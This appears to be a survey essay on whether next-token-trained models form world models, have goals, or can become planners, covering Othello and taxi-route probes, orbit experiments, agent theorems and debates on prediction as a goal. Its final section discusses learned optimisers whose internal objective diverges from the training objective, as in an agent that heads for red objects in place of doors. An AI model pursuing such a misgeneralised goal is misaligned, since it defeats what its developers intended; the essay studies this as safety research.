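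A predictor with limited computing time may also do better with a longer program than the one that generated its data. In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule determines which cells of a grid are alive at the next step. Moving shapes such as "gliders" emerge, although the rule is defined only in terms of single cells and their neighbours. An observer with enough time can run the rule, but one with less time may predict better by learning which shapes there are and how they behave, which takes a longer program than the rule.

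So a predictor's world model may be poorer or richer than the process that produced the data. It is less clear how rich it can get. Finzi and colleagues give only one general proof that high-epiplexity data exists, and it guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. Epiplexity also describes the best program within the time limit, which training may not find.

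### Board games and street maps

The board game Othello has become a standard test of whether predictors have world models. Kenneth Li and others trained transformers on sequences of moves without describing the board or the rules. They could then use a probe to read the positions of the pieces from the models' internal values. When they altered those values to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board.

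A probe's success depends partly on how the researcher describes the state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding that probes of Othello models give different results when researchers label the pieces as the current player's and the opponent's instead of black and white. It also cites work suggesting that an Othello model's computations are closer to a "bag of heuristics" than to a coherent model of the game.

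Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test models through their outputs instead of using probes, with two tests based on the Myhill-Nerode groups. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, given two histories that lead to different states, the model picks out the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

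Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two of Li's Othello models, which had scored similarly on the older tests of legal moves and board probes. The model trained on synthetic games did well on both new tests, but the one trained on championship games did poorly. When two openings led to the same board, the championship model usually treated them as if they led to different boards. It also failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal moves, while the synthetic model kept playing almost perfectly.

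They found the same pattern on a larger scale with taxi routes in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes for randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

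| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. The reconstruction included streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional errors in following a correct map can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction looked much more like the real Manhattan.

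The low distinction score of the model trained on shortest routes is partly a result of predicting its data correctly. Legal turns that lead away from the destination never occur in that data, so the model should give them almost no probability, and a detour puts it in a situation that its training never covered. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the right continuation depends only on the current intersection and the destination, not on how the taxi got there. It also doesn't explain the shortcomings of the random-walk model, whose data included turns of every kind. Still, 74% of that model's routes were valid even when three quarters of its turns were random detours, so a rather incoherent map can be good enough for much driving.

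In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what models carry over from prediction to new tasks. They took models trained on 20 million Othello games and trained them a little further on small datasets in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that works from the board should then give the same label to different games that reach the same board. Pretraining did not help the transformer, which scored 0.70 on this test, compared with 0.71 for a transformer that started from random weights. For a simple recurrent network, pretraining raised the score from 0.23 to 0.63.

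Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the correct boards. When two different boards had the same legal moves, the models were also more likely to treat them alike on other tasks. This fits the training objective, since predicting the next move requires only the information that affects it, and a transformer can use the earlier moves again when it predicts a later one.

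However, transformers sometimes represent more than the next token requires. Adam Shai and others reported in 2024 that a linear map could recover belief states from the internal values of small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. The recovered beliefs included differences that affect only tokens after the next one. Those processes had only a handful of hidden states, far fewer than the number of possible Othello boards.

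### Ellipses and forces

Planetary orbits are a useful test because two theories predict them. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, encoding each coordinate of a planet's position as one of 7,000 tokens. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. The formulas they found made no physical sense, and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they used it on a model with direct access to the planets'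 masses, positions and velocities.

They also fine-tuned the transformer on 100 artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of those masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in similar states. These tests are strong evidence that the model doesn't extrapolate by Newton's laws, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because fine-tuning may not draw on the method the model uses to predict them.

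*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the tokens. Two neighbouring positions get unrelated tokens, so the model has to learn from the data that they are close together. In the transformer from the 2025 study, a linear probe of the token vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Without reliable distances, the model has little chance of calculating a force that depends on distance.

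They trained new transformers that received the coordinates as numbers, with some noise added to make the models more robust. The models' internal representations depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100, linear probes explained about 99.8% of the variation in the measurements of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two, the probes explained about 99.9% for the force and 90% for the ellipse. The models with the longer context also predicted more accurately, since fitting a curve to many points averages out errors.

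Liu and colleagues call the ellipse-based model a curve-fitter and the force-based model a physicist. But if the strength of gravity is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, and vice versa. Both models therefore have the same information about the planet's future, so the Myhill-Nerode argument is no reason to prefer one over the other. The models would differ if another star came close, because the force law would still hold but the planet would leave its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to cope better with such situations, but this is speculation, and training on undisturbed orbits doesn't reward a model for handling them.

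Their experiment was also simpler than the original because gravity had the same strength in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. The evidence comes only from probes, not interventions. Still, the results make it doubtful that the first transformer failed because prediction can never lead to Newton's laws. Its tokens made distances hard to learn, and its long context gave it a better way to predict than using those laws.

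### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model is unavoidable in one setting. An agent receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states, and it can always see the current state. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach A, then B, then take action c", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

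They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, even for an agent that often fails.

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to state t. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with one action and, over 100 tries of a in s, arrive at t at most 60 times. Or it can begin with a different action and arrive at t more than 60 times. A competent agent's first action reveals which outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, the agent bets on "more than 60" when the limit is 60 and on "at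 most 80" when the limit is 80. It switches at a limit close to 70, which gives an estimate of about 0.7.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

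In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops the assumptions that the agent acts deterministically and sees the whole state of the environment. The agent may choose its actions at random, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

A next-token predictor doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises. It receives no goal, and during training its outputs have no effect on the text that comes next. If the tokens were an environment's states and actions, the theorem would be unnecessary, because accurate next-token probabilities would already include the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues count any accurate estimate of those probabilities as a world model if we can calculate it from the agent's behaviour. They point out that being able to calculate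 the estimate doesn't show that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

A second theorem shows that long goals are essential. If an agent is optimal only at goals about the next state, its choices may carry no information about the transition probabilities. This theorem doesn't carry over to next-token predictors, even though their training also scores one step at a time. A short-sighted agent only has to choose the action it prefers, while log loss requires a predictor to output the probabilities themselves.

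The Manhattan models come closer to the theorem's agents, since each receives a destination and outputs turns. They reached new destinations at least 96% of the time with an incoherent map. This is consistent with the theorem, because "reach this corner" is a goal with a single step, and the theorem gives no useful bound for those. On a fixed street map, every transition has probability 0 or 1, so for longer goals the formula gives an error of zero. An agent that had at least some success with every achievable goal in the theorem's set would therefore have to get every street right. None of the Manhattan models had to follow these longer goals, and the trouble that the models trained on shortest routes had with detours suggests they couldn't have.

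A language model trained to follow instructions is closer still, because its prompt contains a goal and its tokens can be actions with real effects. The theorem's implications for such a model depend on how reliably it achieves long combinations of goals, which its log loss on text does not measure.

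## Is minimising prediction error the predictor's goal?

A pure next-token predictor receives no goal, unlike the agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. People often say that its goal is to predict text as accurately as possible. Training does favour weights with low log loss, but whether low log loss is also the trained model's goal is a separate question. Much of the debate about it has focused on text that is extremely hard to predict.

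### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text does not limit a model to the capability of the people who wrote it. One example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A person can write a line by multiplying two primes and putting the product first, but a model has to factor the product to predict the rest of the line.

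Suppose each line of text gives the product of two 1,024-bit primes, followed by the primes themselves, smaller first. The product determines both factors, so a perfect predictor has no loss on them. A predictor that can't factor has a loss of about 1,000 bits on the first factor of every line, although it can then find the second by division.

Another example is a list of hashes followed by their plaintexts. A hash function turns a text into a short, scrambled string that is easy to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover an unpredictable text from the string. Both lists rely on one-way functions, and Arnon and colleagues proved that efficient predictors have excess loss for such functions.

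Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports something the researchers didn't know before the experiment. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also make mistakes, and a predictor has to foresee them. An actress who correctly guesses and acts out the mistakes a person would make isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

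These examples show that log loss can keep falling after a predictor has become more capable than the writers. This is a property of the loss and holds whether or not anyone trains a model. It doesn't imply that training will produce such a predictor, or that a trained model tries to become one.

The primes and hashes are the clearest examples of this, but they are poor examples of what training can reward. Partial progress towards inverting a good hash function doesn't improve any prediction, so gradient descent gets no useful signal, as with a large hidden parity. With news, however, a model that raises the probability of the true outcome from 50% to 60% reduces its loss by 0.26 bits, and it can improve further. If training on prediction makes models more capable than the people who wrote the text, it probably does so on text like news.

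Greater ability also needn't show in what the model writes. A commenter on the post, titotal, objected that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose to a chess engine. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. If a model could always identify the best move, but the players in its data found that move only 30% of the time, it would minimise log loss by giving the move a probability of 30%. The games it generated would therefore contain human mistakes.

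### An experiment with prime factors

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tested a small version of the prime-factor example. They generated 100 million lines, each with two primes below 100,000 followed by their product. They trained one transformer with about 400 million weights to read the lines forwards and another to read them backwards, starting with the product.

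After reading the product, the backward model still had a loss of 12.1 bits on the larger factor, only 0.8 bits less than if it had ignored the product. Once it had seen the larger factor, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly. The forward model had learned to multiply, though imperfectly. Its loss on the product was 6.6 bits, even though the two primes fully determine the product.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the difficulty of factoring. But there are only 9,592 primes below 100,000, so a short program can factor any of these products by trying each prime. The data also contain more lines than the roughly 46 million possible pairs, so most pairs occurred at least once. The failure is therefore evidence about what this network learned to do in a single pass, not evidence that factoring is infeasible. It also doesn't show whether the model had a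 goal that it failed to achieve.

### Harder than being human?

Yudkowsky goes further and says that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that human brains also try to reduce prediction error, on the input from their senses. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood. Comparing the two tasks' difficulty therefore requires a performance threshold for each. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical human, but that compares a near-perfect score on one task with an ordinary score on the other.

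Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point with a variant of rock paper scissors. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, but a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the games. If a trained model wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its abilities from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thought matching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

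Yudkowsky agreed that the comparison fails if it demands perfection on both tasks, and said the post was only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text caps a model's ability. The objection about thresholds doesn't affect that narrower argument, but it does undermine the inference about how models think, because a model with limited resources may never get near the part of the task that requires superhuman ability.

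Kulveit also argues that a predictor with limited resources should often ignore the details Yudkowsky has in mind. If a writer makes a random slip in 2% of words, a model that gives every word a 2% chance of being a slip has an average loss of 0.14 bits per word from this uncertainty. Predicting every slip exactly would remove at most this loss, and might require an enormous amount of computation. For systematic errors, the method that needs the least computation may be to carry out the same faulty procedure as the writer, in which case the predictor works much like an imitator.

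When asked for a hash without access to tools, models have often produced a string that had the right length and characters but was otherwise wrong. A good predictor that can't compute the hash should do this too, so these strings don show that the models were merely parroting hashes, as some readers concluded. For a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, spreading the probability evenly over the 16 possible digits gives a loss of 4 bits per digit, or 256 bits in total. Favouring particular digits without good reason would give a higher loss on average. Sampling from the even distribution produces a random string that looks like a hash.

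Models do much better on base64, an encoding that converts three bytes at a time into four characters. A model can learn the encoding piece by piece, and learning each piece reduces the loss. The two tasks differ in how learnable they are, and they would differ in this way whatever goal we ascribed to the model.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano accepted that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether it does its most useful thinking before predicting what a person would write or by making that prediction. In the first case, the model works out the answer by its own methods and uses it to predict the text. In the second, it predicts the steps a person would write, and those steps lead to the answer.

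Christiano suggests comparing two ways a model can forecast a news event, either by predicting the outcome directly or by predicting the reasoning of a person who thinks about it step by step. If predicting the reasoning gives the better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since models also pick up a lot of knowledge about news that people don't have. A capable enough model would gain little from the human steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before then.

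The hardness results are a reason to expect the second kind of thinking on some tasks. For example, the transformer that Wies and colleagues trained on 32-bit parities found the answer only by predicting the intermediate steps. Human text contains worked solutions to many problems that would be hard to learn by gradient descent from the answers alone.

This doesn't always remain true of the finished model. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues found that many of their models learned an ability by predicting written steps but later no longer needed to write them. To answer Christiano's question for a particular ability, we would need to know how the model learned it and how the model uses it now.

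### A training objective is not yet a goal

During training, the log loss determines how the weights change. It isn't one of the model's inputs, and using the trained model doesn't require calculating it. A model could be a learned optimiser, meaning that it contains an explicit criterion and searches for outputs that satisfy it, but low loss alone doesn't show this.

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation isn't thinking about either. The essay also describes Anthropic's research on how its Claude models predict line breaks. This task is literally next-token prediction, but the mechanism researchers found counts characters. The model represents quantities such as the number of characters in the current line as helical curves in a six-dimensional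 space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves.

The analogy with evolution is loose, because gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss, which is much more direct than selection among whole organisms. So we should expect a model's parts to be closely adapted to prediction. But a part can be adapted to prediction without representing prediction as a goal, as the character counter illustrates.

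### Predicting text backwards

The objective also doesn't determine how well a model will predict. By the chain rule, multiplying the conditional probabilities of a text's tokens gives the same result starting from either end, so a perfect forward predictor and a perfect backward predictor would have the same average loss.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models trained to predict text backwards generally had a higher loss than otherwise identical models trained to predict it forwards. The loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. Backward prediction was also harder in the nine other languages they tried. The gap grew with context length and generally with model size, though the smallest English model did slightly better backwards. Training the tokeniser on reversed text made no difference.

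Their explanation is that forward dependencies tend to be simple, and that inverting a simple rule often gives a complicated one. For example, take 25 random bits x₁, …, x₂₅ and let the text continue with y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃ and so on, modulo 2. Each y depends on at most two of the x's. A backward model reads the y's first and must then predict x₂₅, which is the parity of all 25 y's. The remaining x's are easy, because each is the sum of two bits the model has already seen.

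In experiments on random linear rules of this general type, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models learned rules more easily when each output depended on few inputs. They suggest, more speculatively, that natural language favours simple dependencies in the forward direction because people can pass on a language only if listeners, who hear it forwards, can learn it.

In *LEDOM* (2025), Yin, Cheng and colleagues also found a higher training loss for backward models, with up to seven billion weights and 435 billion tokens of data. As they point out, the chain rule makes the total uncertainty the same in both directions, so the difference has to come from what the models can learn or compute. This rules out their explanation that the text before a token is, on average, more informative about it than the text after it. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, their larger backward model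 scored 39% and the forward model 57%, although both had the same architecture and training data.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that forward and backward models should have indistinguishable learning curves. But its proof reverses the attention mask along with the text, so the model still predicts each token from the same tokens. The proof therefore doesn't compare forward prediction with backward prediction.

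We can't infer from the size of the gap how much ordinary text is hard to predict for Yudkowsky's reasons. Some text puts the answer first and some puts it last, so passages that are hard to predict in one direction partly cancel those that are hard in the other.

### Predictor, simulator, role-player or agent

Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". The term "simulator" comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, who compares a trained model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't, but the laws themselves have no goals. In the same way, a model can generate text by a character with a goal without sharing that goal. A commenter in a discussion of *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes a passage saying that janus doesn't think that GPT is a roleplayer, "only that it roleplays".

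One weakness of the comparison is that log loss rewards correct probabilities however the model obtains them. The model could get them by simulating a writer in detail, but a shortcut would work just as well. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip, but doesn't do so by behaving like a handaxe. Christiano also doubted that a model first works out whom to simulate and then simulates them, even though he thought much of its ability came from copying human thought.

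The role-play view of Murray Shanahan and others is closely related. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. Likewise, a chatbot could be playing any of many characters, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. Shanahan and others don't claim that the model explicitly represents these characters.

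We could test this by asking the chatbot many times to reveal its object from the same point in the game. If the answers differ, it hadn't settled on an object. If they are always the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might derive the same object from the visible text each time. It couldn't have stored a random choice, since it has no private memory between tokens.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more general criterion based on the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. For Dennett, a system has a goal if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and has some advantage over simpler descriptions, even if the goal isn't explicitly represented anywhere inside the system.

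| View | What it counts as the system's goal | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | At most low log loss, as the result that training selected for | Predictions that stay worse than the model could easily make them |
| Simulator | None for the model, though its characters can have goals | A preference that persists whatever character the model generates |
| Role-play | The goal of the character that the model is playing | A commitment that the conversation so far doesn't explain |
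| Intentional stance | The aim that best predicts the system's behaviour | Another aim, or a simpler description, that predicts it better |

These views conflict less than they seem to. A model could be trained to minimise log loss, play a character who wants to win an argument, and be easiest to predict during that argument if we assume the model wants to win. The disagreement is partly about whether "the system" means the weights, the character or the whole pattern of behaviour.

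### Which mistakes are informative?

An observation supports one description of a model over another only if it is more probable under that description. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor a 2,048-bit product on an ordinary computer, so we should expect a model to fail at it whether its goal is to predict, its goal is to be helpful, or it has no goal. The failure is therefore not evidence against a goal of predicting. Success on easy text is also little evidence for that goal, since a simple table of common phrases would predict "jumps" after "The quick brown fox" too.

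Mistakes on feasible tasks can be more informative. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suggest that we should think of a language model doing mathematics as a next-word prediction system that someone is using to solve mathematical problems. If so, the probability of a text should affect the model's accuracy even on tasks where that probability is irrelevant to the right answer.

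One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it requires only a simple rule. By Bayes' rule, however, a statistical system should favour the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

If the first factor were exact, it would be zero for every wrong decoding and the second wouldn't matter. But a trained model's estimates are noisy. Suppose its estimate of the first factor is 20 times higher for "chanted", the correct word, than for "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more likely in that sentence. The product is then 5 times higher for "changed".

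This was a real error. In McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted" as "their names were changed". On sentences altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. The 2024 study covered five models and 11 tasks, and several of GPT-4's results show the same sensitivity to probability:

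| Task | Accuracy when the correct output was probable text | Accuracy when it was improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts but less than 3% with any other. Given a message shifted by 10, it produced a line from *Hamlet* instead of the correct sentence, as we would expect if it got almost no information from the cipher and guessed probable text.

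Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings, which contained no evidence for one shift over another. They then measured the probability each model gave to every shift from 0 to 25. An even distribution would give each shift about 3.8%, but all three models' distributions were clearly uneven. One model put most of its probability on a single shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar famously used a shift of 3, while another spread its probability more widely.

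These results are good evidence that the models didn't apply a general decoding rule exactly, but weaker evidence about the models' goals. A person trying to decode a smudged message would also favour words that make sense, and someone forced to guess the shift might well choose Caesar's. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show a similar sensitivity, and they didn't test people on the same tasks.

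A sharper test would first check whether the model can decode every letter correctly when asked about each one separately. If it can, but still writes the more probable sentence when asked for the whole message, noisy reading is no longer a good explanation. Describing the model as trying to decode the message would then predict its behaviour worse than describing it as continuing text.

### Models with further training

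All of this applies most directly to models trained only on next-token prediction. Developers train deployed models further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for being correct or helpful rather than for matching existing text.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended on the probability of the correct output, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The frequency of the task mattered much less than before. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% and 100%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. On a harder sorting task, in which every word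 began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the much rarer reverse order.

So this further training weakened the influence of next-token prediction but didn't remove it. The accuracy figures are from models released in 2023 and 2024. A model that can run code can now decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python. The model's first guess might still be biased towards probable text, but the program's output wouldn't be.

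Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at its original objective. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, it made worked solutions the usual output, although only a quarter of the original sequences contained them. If the model now gave the short form, which has only the answer, a probability of 1%, its average loss on the original text from the choice between the two forms would rise from 0.8 bits to about 5 bits per sequence. The model has become much better at computing parity and much worse at predicting its original training text, so "it aims to predict that text" no longer describes its behaviour well.

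## Can next-token training produce a goal-directed planner?

A planner predicts the consequences of its possible outputs and chooses the one that best serves a goal. AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a planner whose goal nobody chose. The hardness results seem to be a reason to doubt that it could, because a planner may help only once it is complete, and gradient descent has trouble finding such things.

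### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. If the model it produces also runs such a search, the model is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

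The definition is about internal workings, so good results alone don't show that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

A learned optimiser's objective can differ from the one that training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward whether it planned routes to doors or to red objects. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that looked for red objects would skilfully navigate to the wrong place.

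### The argument from hardness

The argument that next-token training won't produce a planner has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient descent finds a complicated structure only if its parts already lower the loss.
2. The parts of a planner don't lower the loss until the planner is complete.
3. So gradient descent on next-token prediction won't find a planner directly.

The second premise is that a planner resembles a hidden parity. A planner needs a way to generate plans, a way to predict their consequences, a criterion for scoring them, and a connection from the best plan to the next token. If any of these is missing, the others might be useless, just as knowing 49 of a parity's 50 secret positions doesn't help predict its output.

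The theory and experiments on parity support the first premise, except for small all-or-nothing structures. Ordinary networks do find parities of three or four bits, so training can find such a structure if it is small enough.

No theorem supports the second premise. Being able to predict consequences lowers the loss on a lot of text, whether or not the model plans, and a rough score for chess positions helps predict a strong player's moves. If each part of a planner is useful alone and makes the next part easier to learn, a planner is more like a staircase function than a parity.

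One could also accept both premises for text without worked plans, but reply that real training text is full of recipes, proofs, game commentaries and project plans, and that later reinforcement learning rewards plans that succeed. The text and the rewards could each supply the missing intermediate steps, as written steps do for parity.

### A graph task that requires looking ahead

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) tests models on a small planning problem called the path-star task. Several separate paths lead out from a start node. The model receives all the edges in random order, plus the start node and a goal node at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal.

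Suppose the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8, and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only hard token is 5, because the model has to trace the path back from 8 to choose it. Training supplies the correct earlier tokens, so after 5 the model can find 2 by looking up the edge 5→2.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they were right about as often as random guessing would be, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers replaced the first node after the start with a random neighbour of the start, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

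Looking up the next edge is easy to learn, and it removes the loss on every node except the hard one. With five paths, the loss on that node is still log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and tracing only part of the way back doesn't reduce it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search then grows exponentially with the number of lookups. If training had to choose each of four lookups separately from ten candidate operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only one would give the right node. A network that used the same weights for each lookup would have only ten options to try.

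Even models trained from scratch learned the task when the training text gave the path in reverse, starting from the goal, so that each token required only a single lookup. Supplying correct earlier tokens helped in the parity experiments because the useful steps came before the answer. It doesn't help when this task's path is written forward, because the useful steps come after the token that depends on them.

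*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* argues that the failure comes from excess supervision and does not show a general flaw in next-token prediction. The paper confirms that an eight-layer transformer fails on graphs with only nine nodes, even after 100 million training examples. But small changes made the task learnable, such as listing each path's edges in order (though still mixed with edges from other paths) or hiding some of the correct earlier tokens during training.

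Hiding tokens creates intermediate problems. If 5 is hidden, the model has to predict 2 by going back one step from the goal. Predicting 5 then takes only one more step. The paper argues that this decomposition matters more than blocking the shortcut. It also reports that success fell as the graphs grew, so these changes are not a general method for learning to search.

Other researchers have changed the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains models to also predict their next internal state, and reports close to 100% success on every path-star graph tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trains models to predict two tokens at once and finds that they reason backwards from the goal. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) lets a model run several steps ahead on its internal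 vectors before it outputs a token, and trains those steps on the tokens that follow. The resulting models beat the baselines on mazes and Sudoku.

These results are good evidence for the first premise, because networks that could learn the task failed when training didn't reward partial progress and succeeded when it did. They are weak evidence for the second premise, because Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task so that partial planning would be useless. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author may need to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict, but they didn't test this.

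### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a less artificial test. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each square as a token and chooses a move in one pass.

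They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each had a single best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as a move. They then patched the network's internal values one square at a time, replacing them with values from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land would typically lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Patching even the most influential of the unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%.

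One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing that connection cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about moves up to seven ahead and about alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

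These results count against the second premise. Seeing even one move ahead helps in chess because it reveals captures and immediate checkmates, so look-ahead can develop gradually. The training data also helped. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learned to predict how often a tree search had visited each move. Its labels therefore included the results of planning but not the steps.

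Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely and don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. Their experiments also don't show that the network scores many plans against an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

### Planning a few words ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans without writing the plan down. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

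Being able to read future words from a model's internal values doesn't show that the model plans. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the next several numbers from those values, but the model can continue the list without planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always predicted "a". In the larger models, the researchers found internal features that represented the coming word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models predict it more often.

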